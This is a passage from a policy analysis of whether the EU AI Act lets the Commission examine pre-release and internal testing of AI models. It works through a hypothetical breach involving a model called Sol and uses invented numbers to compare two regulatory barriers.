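The Commission has better arguments. One of the two models in the breach was Sol, which Stan called OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the exclusion would not cover tests of it, and the Commission would have a considerably stronger case than it would with an unreleased model.

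The Act may also apply to models that a company uses internally before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, regards the question as open but sets out several readings under which it applies to such use, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. It explains that a provider also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not uses of models with systemic risk.

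This could close a long gap between internal use and release. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. But Pistillo accepts that the Act probably doesn't cover tests before any internal use. The Act also defines putting a system into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union", so a laboratory in California could argue that its internal work falls outside that definition. California's own law on frontier models expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

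Once a model is on the market, the Commission can examine how the company tested it before release. Pistillo notes that the duties on systemic risk apply throughout the model's life, including development before release. In the example, the company could not withhold the January report just because the test took place before the February launch.

The doubt makes voluntary information more important for an unreleased model. If the Commission could compel nothing, c would be zero, and the two modelled barriers would give the same result. With the invented numbers, the Commission would act in time on 36% of relevant facts without a barrier and 42% with either one (35% if a₁ were 0.5). But action before release would achieve less, because the Commission could advise the company or prepare a request for launch day but probably could not order the company to stop testing.
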